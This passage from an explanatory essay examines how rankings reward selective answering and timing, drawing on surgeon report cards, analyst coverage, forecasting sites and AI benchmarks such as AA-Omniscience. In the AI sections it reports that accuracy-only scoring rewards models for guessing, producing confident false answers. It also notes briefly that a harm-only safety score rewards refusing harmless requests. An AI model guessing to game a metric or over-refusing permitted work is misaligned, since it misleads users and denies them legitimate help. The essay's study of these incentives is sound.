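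If doctors stopped performing PCI on their riskiest patients, the death rate among untreated patients would rise even if PCI had no effect on survival, because the untreated group would now include those high-risk patients. The death rate among treated patients would fall for the same reason. Shahian and colleagues consider the higher death rate among untreated patients compelling evidence of harm, but only the death rate for all patients, treated and untreated, can show whether harm occurred. The two studies disagree on that rate.

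The results may differ less than they seem to. If 5 more patients in every 100 had PCI and it saved the lives of one in ten of them, the overall death rate would fall by only half a percentage point. Joynt and colleagues might have missed a change that small. An effect of this size also makes Waldo and colleagues' 21% look too large to be explained by missed procedures alone, and some of it probably reflects other differences between the states.

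### Excluding the sickest patients

New York tried to fix the problem by excluding patients in cardiogenic shock from its published PCI death rates, first as a trial in 2006 and 2007, then permanently from 2008. Cardiologists could then treat these patients without risking a worse score.

McCabe and others studied 45,977 patients who had a heart attack and shock in New York or one of four other states between 2002 and 2012. Zimmet reports that after public reporting standards changed in New York, the share of these patients there who had PCI rose from 30.5% to 39.7%, and the share who died in the hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that the chance of PCI rose by 28% in New York and 9% in the other states, according to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016). The risk of death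 fell by 24% in New York and 9% elsewhere.

Yet the extra procedures cannot explain the whole fall in deaths, even if each one saved a life, because PCI rates rose by 9 points while death rates fell by nearly 12. Doctors may also have become better at treating shock, or they may have begun to diagnose it in less severely ill patients, who were more likely to survive anyway.

In *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016) found less reason to credit the new rule. They matched patients in New York with similar patients in Michigan, which had no public reporting.

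| Share of matched patients in shock who had PCI | 2002–2005 | 2006–2007 | 2008–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |

PCI became more common in New York, but it increased even more in Michigan, where reporting had not changed. Comparisons with New Jersey and California gave largely similar results. The matched sample had only 2,126 patients, so its estimates are less precise than those of McCabe and colleagues, who used records from entire states. Excluding patients in shock probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain from these two studies. In both studies, New York doctors still treated a smaller share of patients in shock than doctors elsewhere.

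Kirtane, Nallamothu and Moses suggested in an editorial, quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *Public reporting of PCI may dissuade physicians from treating high-risk patients*, that excluding patients in shock from the scores may not be enough. They also wanted a strict definition of shock, so that doctors could not remove other risky patients from their scores by labeling them as in shock. But under a strict definition, doctors may fear that a patient who seems to be in shock will not qualify. Zimmet notes that after the change, more patients in shock had a test that measures pressure inside the heart, which is one way to prove that a patient qualifies.

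A later exclusion had no detectable effect. In 2010, New York stopped counting some patients who had been in cardiac arrest and were in a coma. *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017) compared heart attack patients with cardiac arrest in New York and several other states. New York patients were 21% less likely than the others to have PCI before the exclusion and 18% less likely after it, a difference between the two periods that could easily be chance. The exclusion applied to only some of these patients, and doctors may not have known in time which ones it would cover. Or doctors may have been holding back for reasons unrelated to their scores.

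### Whether refusals spare patients futile treatment

Some patients are so ill that a procedure would only add to their suffering. Joynt and colleagues recognized that their results could mean doctors were avoiding futile or unnecessary procedures, according to Harvard School of Public Health's *Heart attack patients in states with public reporting less likely to receive* (2012). If so, public reporting might be correcting a tendency to overtreat.

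Adi, Ramsis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, studied patients in shock at 11 hospitals between 2016 and 2022. Doctors used invasive treatment for 87% of them. When they did not, the most common reasons in their notes were uncertainty about whether the patient's brain had recovered (35%), the wishes of the patient or family (29%) and other medical conditions (25%).

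Doctors could have these reasons even in a state without report cards. But a doctor worried about a score would be unlikely to write that down, and could cite an uncertain prognosis as a respectable reason to wait. Adi and colleagues still suspect that fear of a bad result affects the decision. They found that 81% of the patients who did not have invasive treatment died, compared with 27% of those who did. The patients who did not have it were older and sicker to begin with, so the difference is weak evidence of whether it would have saved them.

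The argument that doctors withheld only useless treatment is weakest for patients in shock. Their risk of dying is very high, but Shahian and colleagues note that quickly restoring blood flow to the heart offers them the best chance of survival. A doctor who refuses everyone with a high predicted risk will therefore refuse some of the patients with the most to gain. Dranove and colleagues also found that sicker heart attack patients had more heart failure after report cards were introduced, which is further evidence against the argument.

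Refusals can help when another doctor is better able to do the procedure. British trainee surgeons told Ganeshan and Baburi that publishing scorecards had stopped some less experienced surgeons from attempting reckless operations. But one trainee described a surgeon who would not repair a heart valve if there was a small chance the patient would need a second operation, although many of the valves could have been repaired. That surgeon's patients still got an operation, but perhaps not the best one for them.

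### Counting patients who go untreated

Dranove and colleagues suggested publishing results for all patients with an illness, rather than only those who have a particular operation. If a hospital's score covered all its heart attack patients, refusing to operate on one of them would not remove that patient's death from the score. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness in the 1990s, and the researchers found no robust evidence that doctors there shifted treatment toward healthier patients. This is only mildly encouraging, because those reports used less detailed records and may have had little influence on doctors.

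The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees American transplant centers, reviews those whose transplants fail unusually often. A center can decline an organ offered for one of its patients, and it has a reason to do so if a failed transplant would hurt its record. OPTN's *Enhance transplant program performance monitoring system* describes a reform meant to increase the number of transplants by putting less emphasis on results after surgery. Reviewers now also look at how often a center accepts organs and how many of its patients die while waiting, so a center that turns down too many organs can do badly on those measures.

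In November 2024, the network's board went further and approved looser limits on transplant failures so that fewer centers would face review, according to OPTN's *Spring 2025 MPSC metrics overview* (2025). The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which calculates the measures, reports in *For transplant center professionals* that the new limits took effect on March 6, 2025, and that the limits for child patients did not change.

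Centers still have some reason to be selective. The reform left the registry's public ratings in place, including those for results after a transplant. The measure of deaths among waiting patients also counts only people a center has put on its list, so a center can keep a very ill person out of that figure by never listing them.

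## Choosing which questions to answer

Surgeons can keep a risky patient out of their published results by refusing to operate. Analysts, forecasters and AI models can likewise skip hard questions, which helps their ranking if unanswered questions are ignored. A ranking that counts unanswered questions as wrong encourages guessing instead.

### Companies that analysts leave out

Stock analysts tend to cover companies they expect to do well. In *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, McNichols and O'Brien (1997) studied 523 analysts at 129 brokers, who covered 3,774 companies. *The Trouble with Good News* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1997) summarizes the results. Analysts added stocks when they had favorable information about them and dropped stocks when the information was unfavorable. Companies that analysts had just added earned a higher return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders'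 investment) than those they already covered. Companies that analysts dropped earned a lower return, and those that no analyst in the sample covered earned a lower return still.

When pessimistic analysts stay silent, the consensus is too optimistic even if every published forecast is honest. Suppose five analysts believe that a company will earn $1.80, $1.90, $2.00, $2.10 and $2.20 a share. If the two most pessimistic don't publish their forecasts, the consensus is $2.10 instead of $2.00.

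In *Analysts' Selective Coverage and Subsequent Performance of Newly Public Firms*, Das, Guo and Zhang (2005) inferred what analysts believed about companies from which ones they did not cover. For 4,082 companies that went public between 1986 and 2000, the researchers used size, underwriters and other known influences to predict how many analysts would cover each one. They then compared the prediction with the number who covered it in the first six months.

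Companies with more analysts than predicted did better afterwards. Over the three years starting in the seventh month after the offering, the third of companies with the least coverage relative to prediction returned 8.0% a year less than similar companies. The third with the most coverage returned 0.7% a year more. They also had higher returns on assets in each of the next three years. Analysts seem to have known more about these companies than they published, although the coverage itself may have helped some companies by drawing investors' attention.

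The evidence that rankings cause this behavior is thin. Both studies measured which companies analysts choose, not whether a ranking affects the choice, and analysts have other good reasons to avoid weak companies. McNichols suggests, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, that good news generates more trades and that analysts want to stay on good terms with company managers, who are sources of information and potential banking clients. Das and colleagues add that undue optimism can hurt an analyst's reputation, so an analyst with a low opinion of a company may find it safest to publish nothing. Lee and So (2016), in *Uncovering Expected Returns*, assume more simply that analysts have limited time and strongly prefer to spend it on companies that perform better.

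McNichols also suggested that analysts want a reputation for picking winners, and a ranking could strengthen that motive. But a ranking based on accuracy would normally reward a correct "sell" as well as a correct "buy", so an analyst who expected a company to do badly would have a reason to say so. The All-Star poll may encourage silence more than an accuracy ranking does, because clients vote partly based on the access analysts give them to company managers, and managers may refuse to talk to an analyst who criticizes them.

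### How StarMine allows for coverage

StarMine's scores limit what analysts can gain by choosing favorable stocks. Fidelity's *LSEG StarMine* describes a score from 1 to 100 that compares each research firm's recommendations in a sector over 24 months with those of other firms. A firm does well on a stock if it recommends buying and the stock beats its industry, or recommends selling and the stock lags. StarMine averages the firm's scores on all the stocks it rates in the sector, then adjusts the result for differences in coverage between firms.

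Comparing recommendations with their industry prevents a firm from ranking high just because it covers a booming industry. If an industry's shares rise 30% and an analyst's recommended stock rises 25%, the recommendation counts as a failure. StarMine's 2007 awards for analysts of Hong Kong and Chinese companies also compared analysts with their industry, and merged industries too small to rank separately, according to the South China Morning Post.

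Those awards also accounted for changes in coverage. StarMine updated an analyst's simulated portfolio whenever the analyst added or dropped a stock. An analyst who had wrongly recommended buying a stock could therefore avoid further losses by dropping it, but could not erase the losses already made. An analyst who expected the stock to keep lagging could earn credit by rating it a "sell", but not by dropping it.

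Fidelity also applies a minimum, but to stocks rather than analysts. It shows a combined score for a stock only if at least four firms rate it. A minimum number of stocks per analyst would instead limit the effect of luck. Suppose luck typically moves an analyst's score on one stock by 30 points. It would move an average over 25 stocks by 6 points, but an average over four stocks by 15. Without a minimum or an adjustment, analysts who cover few stocks would tend to fill both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

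Groysberg and colleagues used a formula that ranks everyone who covers a stock by the size of their error. Under this formula, an analyst gains nothing by covering a company that everybody can predict, but can still gain by covering one that only weak analysts follow.

### Easy questions and average scores

On a forecasting site, a raw average makes it profitable to pick easy questions. A forecaster who knows that an event has probability p, and reports it, has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%. Answering a question improves the forecaster's average only if p(1 − p) is below that average. A forecaster with an average of 0.10 should therefore skip every question whose probability is between about 11% and 89%, even when they know the exact probability. (Sempere, in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, describes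 the same incentive, but the formula given there would put the range at 32% to 68%, which is too narrow.)

Suppose a site asks 100 questions. The true probability is 95% for 20 of them, 80% for 40 and 60% for the other 40. One forecaster always knows the true probability, and a weaker one is always 10 percentage points off. The table shows their expected results under an average and under a total. In the total, each answer counts as 0.25 minus its Brier score, so a skipped question and a forecast of 50% both add zero.

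| Forecaster | Questions answered | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Total points (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | All 100 | 0.170 | 8.05 |
| Perfect | The 20 near-certain ones | 0.048 | 4.05 |
| Weaker | All 100 | 0.180 | 7.05 |
| Weaker | The 20 near-certain ones | 0.058 | 3.85 |

A weaker forecaster who answers only near-certain questions gets a much better average score than a perfect forecaster who answers everything. Ranking by total score corrects this but rewards volume, so a weaker forecaster who answers everything beats a perfect one who has time for only 20 questions. Metaculus's baseline leaderboard rewards volume in this way. Sempere thought that under an older Metaculus points system, someone could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community forecast on every question.

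### Repairs on forecasting sites

Metaculus's peer score and Good Judgment Open's comparison with the median both judge forecasters against others on the same question. Easy questions give nobody much of an advantage, because everyone does well on them. Forecasters gain most by choosing questions on which the crowd is most wrong. Sempere considers this incentive less of a problem, and it may even be useful, since it directs good forecasters to the questions where they can improve the consensus most.

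A relative score can still reward selectivity if the site averages it over only the questions a forecaster answered. Suppose a forecaster can beat the others by 20 points on each of 10 questions and by 5 points on each of another 90. Answering all 100 gives an average of 6.5 points and a total of 650. Answering only the first 10 raises the average to 20 but lowers the total to 200.

Another repair is to fill in the missing forecasts. Sempere suggests giving forecasters the community median on every question until they enter their own forecast, then averaging over all the questions. A skipped question then adds nothing to the gap between the forecaster and the community, so this average ranks people in the same order as their total gains over the community. In the last example, the forecaster would do best to answer all 100 questions. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open already do something similar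 within a question by counting time without a forecast as time with no advantage over the others.

Filling in the median gives people who answer nothing the community's score, which is better than many individuals' scores. A site could fill in 50% instead. In the example with 100 questions, the perfect forecaster who answered only the near-certain ones would then average 0.21, worse than the 0.17 for answering everything. But this would penalize someone who joined late or knew about only one subject.

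ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty instead. Suppose one model answers only easy questions, on which the average Brier score is 0.05, and gets 0.04. Another answers only hard questions, on which the average is 0.22, and gets 0.19. The first has the better raw score, but it beat the average by 0.01 and the second beat it by 0.03. The calculation has to estimate skill and difficulty together, because a question may look easy just because good forecasters chose it. This requires some forecasters who answered both kinds of question. Even then, specialists can gain by choosing questions that are easy for them but hard for others.

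Coverage thresholds set a minimum number of questions a forecaster must answer to be ranked. Sempere gives the example of Good Judgment Open, where becoming a superforecaster takes more than 100 predictions as well as a high rank. A threshold reduces the role of luck, but forecasters still have some reason to pick easy questions. If the example site required 40 answers, the perfect forecaster could add 20 of the 80% questions to the near-certain ones and average 0.104, still much better than the 0.170 for answering everything.

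The surest fix is to require everyone to answer every question, which Sempere also proposes. This is practical for AI models and short contests, but on a public site with hundreds of questions, many people would leave or enter careless forecasts to meet the requirement.

### Why accuracy scores make AI models guess

Most AI benchmarks effectively require models to answer every question, because they count "I don't know" as wrong. This rewards guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked for a birthday it doesn't know. If it guesses a date, it has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, but if it admits it doesn't know, it is certain to score nothing.

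Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that scoring that rewards guessing helps explain why AI models keep hallucinating, or making plausible but false statements. They proved that when a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers out of 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may get 3 or 4 while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

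Developers use such scores to decide which training methods to adopt and which models to release, so a method that makes a model more cautious can seem to make it worse. In this account, hallucinations also arise from the first stage of training, when a model learns by predicting text and can't learn a reliable pattern for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should in theory get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. The argument about scoring explains why later training doesn't remove more of these errors.

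To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. A model that is right with probability p can then expect this from answering:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% makes a wrong answer cost one point, and a threshold of 90% makes it cost nine. (The 2025 paper gives the cost at 75% as two points, but the formula gives three.)

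Suppose model A answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B abstains on 30 of them and gets 58 right and 12 wrong.

| Confidence threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain accuracy) | 0 | 60 | 58 |
| 50% | 1 | 20 | 46 |
| 75% | 3 | −60 | 22 |
| 90% | 9 | −300 | −50 |

Model A leads only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than one-fourteenth of a point. If the two models know the same things and A guesses where B abstains, A's 30 guesses add 2 right answers and 28 wrong ones. At the highest penalty in the table, both models answer so often that a model that never answered would outscore them.

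OpenAI gives a real example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is more accurate by two percentage points. But if each correct answer added one point and each error subtracted one, the newer model would score higher, with −4 per 100 questions against −51.

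A later test suggests that the newer model was less accurate because it abstained, not because it knew less. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran a similar pair of models on the same questions, and o4-mini was again more accurate, at 20.6% to GPT-5-mini's 16.0%. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%.

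They also tested whether the scoring rule would discourage a developer from adopting a simple way to reduce errors. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table gives the results on 4,326 SimpleQA questions, as a percentage of the highest possible score.

| Model | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with it | Score without the check, if errors cost 1 | Score with it, if errors cost 1 |
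|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when errors were penalized. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. The experiment demonstrates the incentive, but it does not show how often developers have rejected such methods for this reason.

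Kalai and colleagues want each benchmark question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Otherwise, a developer has to choose one level of caution for every test, though the best level depends on an unstated penalty. With the penalty stated, the check helped all four models at every penalty the researchers tried. At a penalty of zero, however, they replaced abstaining with choosing the better of the two answers, so that result doesn't show that abstaining can raise accuracy.

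Stating the rules did not make the models cautious enough. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to answer nothing. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users seldom specify how confident an answer should be. A model could learn to follow a stated threshold and still guess too freely in ordinary conversation.

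### Leaderboards that penalize errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a leaderboard with an error penalty in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is:

score = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) ÷ all questions

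Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, so answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence.

The penalty changed the order considerably. Of the 36 models in the first ranking, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. But GPT-5 gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on 81% of the questions it didn't get right, so it scored about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but abstained much more often, and scored about −6. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8 and 36% accuracy. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues consider this a minor problem in practice, because even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

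The leaderboard also publishes a hallucination rate, which is a model's wrong answers as a share of all the questions it did not answer correctly. Model A's rate would be 100%, because it never abstains, and model B's would be 29% (12 of 42). This rate should not be used as a ranking on its own, because a model can lower it by abstaining on everything. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. A safety score that counts only harmful answers has the same weakness if a model can improve it by refusing harmless requests.

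A fixed penalty cannot suit every use. A 50% confidence threshold may be reasonable for trivia but is far too low for a drug dose. Models taking the test are also told to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A model that abstains under these instructions may still guess when a user doesn't give them.

Kalai and colleagues argue that separate hallucination tests will have little effect as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has partly addressed this objection by adding AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its main ranking, the Intelligence Index (*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*). In version 5.0, accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations another 5%, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*. With these weights, model A would get 6.0 points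 toward the index and model B 9.4, so B's caution would more than make up for its slightly lower accuracy.

### Whether developers changed their models

Google's models show the clearest sign of a change. Gemini 3 Pro took first place soon after AA-Omniscience appeared, with a score of 13, mainly because of its high accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It still often guessed when it lacked the answer. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash did too, with a hallucination rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*.

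In February 2026, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 17 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the gain to fewer wrong guesses. Accuracy hardly changed, at 55% compared with 56% in Artificial Analysis' listing. The hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. That rate applies to the roughly 45% of questions the model did not get right, so the fall accounts for about 17 points, which is the whole gain.

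The improvement continued. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but came third with a score of 46. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Models did about equally well on the published and secret questions, so the high scores do not seem to come from memorizing the published ones.

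Google clearly made its models guess less, but the leaderboard may not have been the reason. *Gemini Takes the Lead* notes that Google disclosed little about how it trained Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google could have been responding to customers, who also dislike invented answers. Still, developers have begun to use this kind of scoring themselves. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that, like AA-Omniscience, subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

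OpenAI did not move steadily in the same direction. In April 2026, its GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. But it gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten of the questions it didn't get right, according to the website Live in the Future. By September, GPT-6 Astra led the penalized ranking with 44 points, although three entries for Claude models had the highest accuracy, at 65% to 67%. Since GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was no higher than theirs, its score implies a hallucination rate of at most about 60%, well below GPT-5.5's.

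## Choosing when to be scored

A forecaster who has to answer every question may still be able to choose when to answer, and waiting usually improves the score. Suppose an event has a 70% chance today. News next month has a three-in-four chance of raising that to 90%, and otherwise will lower it to 10%. A forecaster who reports 70% today has an expected Brier score of 0.21. One who waits for the news and then reports 90% or 10% accordingly has an expected score of 0.09, which is better because lower Brier scores are more accurate. The two forecasters are equally skilled, but only the early forecast helps someone who has to make a decision this month.

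### What a month's delay is worth to an analyst

Stock analysts update their forecasts at different times, so some forecasts are older than others. Chan, Ikenberry and colleagues (2004), in *Are all analysts equal?*, measured how much this matters, using forecasts of American companies' annual earnings from 1984 to 2002. They took each analyst's latest forecast as of six months before the end of a company's financial year, excluding any more than 100 days old. Like Groysberg and colleagues, they scored the forecasts on each stock by rank, but from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100.

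Each extra day of age lowered a forecast's score by about 0.0018. This effect is small, but so are the effects of the things investors take as signs of skill.

| Difference between two analysts covering the same stock | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Forecast is 30 days older | −0.054 |
| Best possible record over the past three years instead of the worst possible | +0.038 |
| Works for a broker with at least 50 analysts | +0.02 |
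| Is an *Institutional Investor* All-Star | +0.01 |

An analyst with the worst possible record could match the accuracy of one with the best by publishing a forecast three weeks later. Luck matters far more than any of these factors, which together explained less than 3% of the variation in scores on individual stocks. But luck tends to even out over many stocks, while an analyst who always publishes late gets the same advantage every time. Older forecasts may also score worse partly because analysts who seldom update them do less research.

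*Analyst forecast accuracy* (Clement, 1999) found that analysts were more accurate if they had more experience or a larger employer, and less accurate if they followed many companies or industries. But the more accurate analysts might simply have been publishing later.

Kim, Lobo and Song (2011), in *Analyst Characteristics, Timing of Forecast Revisions, and Analyst Forecasting Ability*, studied 242,701 revisions of quarterly forecasts from 1990 to 2009. On average, analysts first revised their forecasts 19 trading days after the company reported its previous quarter's earnings. They tended to wait longer if they had more experience, had been more accurate the previous quarter, worked for larger brokers or followed fewer companies. In a ranking based on the size of their errors, these analysts would therefore get credit for waiting as well as for skill.

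To separate the two, Kim and colleagues compared the error of each revised forecast with the error of the previous day's consensus. Analysts who had accurate records, worked for large employers and followed few companies still did better, so timing did not fully explain their advantage. But the comparison may not remove the whole benefit of waiting, because some forecasts in a consensus are weeks old and an analyst can beat them by using more recent news.

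### Leaders and followers

Investors may learn more from the analysts who publish first than from those who are most accurate. Cooper, Day and Lewis (2001), in *Following the leader*, ranked analysts by how early they published and found that the leaders' forecasts moved share prices more than the followers'. Rankings based on timeliness were also more informative than rankings based on accuracy. An investor who picks analysts from an accuracy ranking may end up with followers who are good at refining the leaders' forecasts.

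Later forecasts are sometimes more valuable than early ones, though. Kim and Song (2009), in *Analyst Characteristics and the Timing of Forecast Revision*, describe two studies with different results. For annual earnings, Clement and Tse found that later forecasts were more accurate but moved prices less. For quarterly earnings, Ivković and Jegadeesh found that later revisions were both more accurate and more informative. One reason may be that many early revisions mostly repeat what the company has just announced. In Kim, Lobo and Song's data, over a quarter of revisions came on the day of an earnings report or the day after. A revision six weeks later is more likely to contain something the analyst found out independently.

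Guttman (2010), in *The timing of analysts' earnings forecasts*, modeled how analysts choose when to publish. Each analyst starts with some private information and learns more over time, but investors learn too, so a forecast is worth less to them the later it arrives. In the model, analysts who start with the best information publish early, while those who learn fastest wait. Similar analysts publish at about the same time, and very different analysts publish further apart. The finding that experienced analysts publish later fits this model if experience mainly helps them learn faster.

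Kim and colleagues also discuss a model by Chen in which analysts choose when to forecast so as to convince the public that they are skilled. Analysts with good reputations wait, because they have little to gain from an early forecast and a lot to lose if it is wrong. An analyst could publish early and then revise often, but clients may take frequent revisions as a sign that the earlier forecasts were poorly informed.

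None of these studies shows that analysts delay because of a published ranking, since none compared ranked analysts with unranked ones, or the same analysts before and after a ranking began. Analysts also have other reasons to wait. *Analyst Pessimism and Forecast Timing (Digest Summary)* (Joshi 2013) describes research in which analysts who were pessimistic about a company's earnings tended to publish later than their colleagues, perhaps for the same reasons that lead some pessimists not to cover a company at all.

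The All-Star poll may even encourage analysts to publish sooner, since its voters value quick responses. Stickel found that All-Stars also issue forecasts more often than other analysts, which we would not expect if they were holding back to protect their accuracy.

### How StarMine credits early forecasts

A ranking can reward accuracy without rewarding delay if it scores a forecast on every day that it stands. StarMine's *Security analyst estimates performance viewing system and method*, a patent granted in 2006, describes how to do this:

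1. For each day, compare the error of the analyst's current estimate with the average error of all the estimates current on that day.
2. Divide the difference by a measure of how hard the company's earnings were to predict, such as the average error or the spread of the estimates.
3. Give the analyst a neutral score for any day without an estimate.
4. Average the daily scores over the period, which is 91 days for a quarter.

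Suppose a company ends up reporting earnings of $2.00 a share. For the first 81 days of the quarter, analysts' estimates are off by 20 cents on average. The company then updates investors, and for the last 10 days the average error is 4 cents. One analyst forecasts $1.90 on the first day and never revises it. Another publishes nothing until the update and then forecasts $1.98.

A ranking based on final forecasts would put the late analyst first, with an error of 2 cents against the early analyst's 10. Under the daily method, the early analyst beats the average by 10 cents for 81 days and trails it by 6 cents for 10 days, an average advantage of about 8 cents a day. The late analyst beats the average by 2 cents for 10 days and gets a neutral score for the other 81, an average advantage of only 0.2 cents a day. Dividing by each day's average error narrows the gap, but the early analyst remains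 well ahead.

The patented method can also weight some days more than others, so the credit for an early forecast depends on the weights StarMine chooses. For its 2007 awards in Hong Kong and China, StarMine scored analysts from 0 to 100, with 50 as the average. Analysts could score above 50 only if their estimates were both significantly different from other analysts' and more accurate, according to the South China Morning Post. When Thomson Reuters (2014), which then owned StarMine, announced that year's American awards, its head of research for the ratings said winners had "scored well for issuing estimates that were timely and different from consensus".

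The patent also describes a separate measure of leadership. It takes the number of times an analyst revised an estimate before most others did, subtracts the number of times they revised after most others, and divides by their total number of estimates. An analyst with six early revisions and two late ones out of ten estimates would score 0.4. The measure doesn't take accuracy into account, so an analyst could score well by revising early to forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

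StarMine treats timing differently when it combines analysts' forecasts into one. According to LSEG's *StarMine SmartEstimates*, the combined forecast gives the most weight to recent estimates from analysts with accurate records. This suits an investor who wants the best forecast available today. If StarMine ranked analysts the same way, it would reward them for waiting to make their forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast over the life of a question

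Forecasting sites face the same choice. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens at the end. An early forecaster says 70% on the first day and never changes it. A late forecaster says nothing for 90 days and then says 90%. The crowd's forecast is 60% for the first 90 days and 95% for the last 10.

| Scoring rule | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
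| Brier score of the last forecast | 0.09 | 0.01 | Late |
| Average Brier score over days with a forecast | 0.09 | 0.01 | Late |
| Average Brier score over all 100 days, counting missing days as 50% | 0.09 | 0.226 | Early |
| Average improvement on the crowd's Brier score over all 100 days | 0.054 | −0.001 | Early |

The late forecaster looks far better under the first two rules, even though their forecast was worse than the crowd's on every day it stood. If the early forecaster had also moved to 90% for the last 10 days, scoring only the last forecast would make the two equal and ignore the early forecaster's first 90 days of useful forecasts.

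Metaculus's peer score and Good Judgment Open's daily comparison with the median work much like the last rule, so someone who joins a question late can gain only during the remaining time.

These rules also penalize people who don't keep their forecasts up to date. In the example, the early forecaster loses part of a large lead in the last 10 days by not reacting to news that everyone else has seen. Forecasters with time to check their questions every morning can outrank better-informed people who check once a month. For some contests, Metaculus instead uses a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast in place at a set time. Everyone has had the same time to gather information by then, and nobody has to keep updating afterwards.

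Averaging over time creates another problem when a question can end early. Suppose a question asks whether an event will happen within two months, and the chance is 20% in each month if it has not happened already, or 36% overall. If the site averages scores over only the time the question was open, a first-month forecast counts in full when the event happens in the first month, but only half when the question runs for both months. Early endings always mean "yes", so a forecaster maximizes their expected score by saying 47% in the first month instead of 36%.

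Metaculus removes the incentive to misreport forecasts by dividing each score by the time the question was scheduled to stay open. On a two-month question, a forecast for the first month then counts for half whether or not the question closes early, so forecasters again do best by reporting what they believe. The drawback is that someone who correctly predicts an early event gets fewer points than they might expect.

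ForecastBench mostly takes away developers' choice of timing. It gives AI models the same deadline for each new set of questions, so a developer cannot wait for more news while its competitors answer.

### Deaths after day 30

Surgeons may have some influence over when a death is recorded, even though they usually cannot postpone an urgent operation to help their scores. Many report cards count only deaths within 30 days of surgery. If a patient is on life support with little hope of recovery, a surgeon could keep the death out of the published rate by encouraging the family to continue treatment until day 31, which might prolong the patient's suffering.

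If surgeons often kept patients alive until day 31 to improve their scores, deaths should be unusually rare just before day 30 and unusually common just after it. Hua and others (2017) looked for this pattern among bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York. Massachusetts published deaths within 30 days, while New York also counted later deaths if the patient was still in the hospital. A surgeon in New York therefore had much less to gain from the delay.

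The researchers found no jump in the daily risk of death around day 30 in either state. This is good evidence against routine delays, but it can't rule out occasional ones. Only about 2% of bypass patients died in the hospital, most of them well before day 30, so a few postponed deaths a year would be hard to see in the figures. Those few could still change an individual surgeon's rating.

New York's rule is a simple safeguard against such delays. A longer period, such as the 90 days England uses for bowel cancer surgery, also helps, since few patients dying after an operation could be kept alive that long. But a longer period also includes more deaths unrelated to the surgeon's work.

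### Releasing a model to take first place

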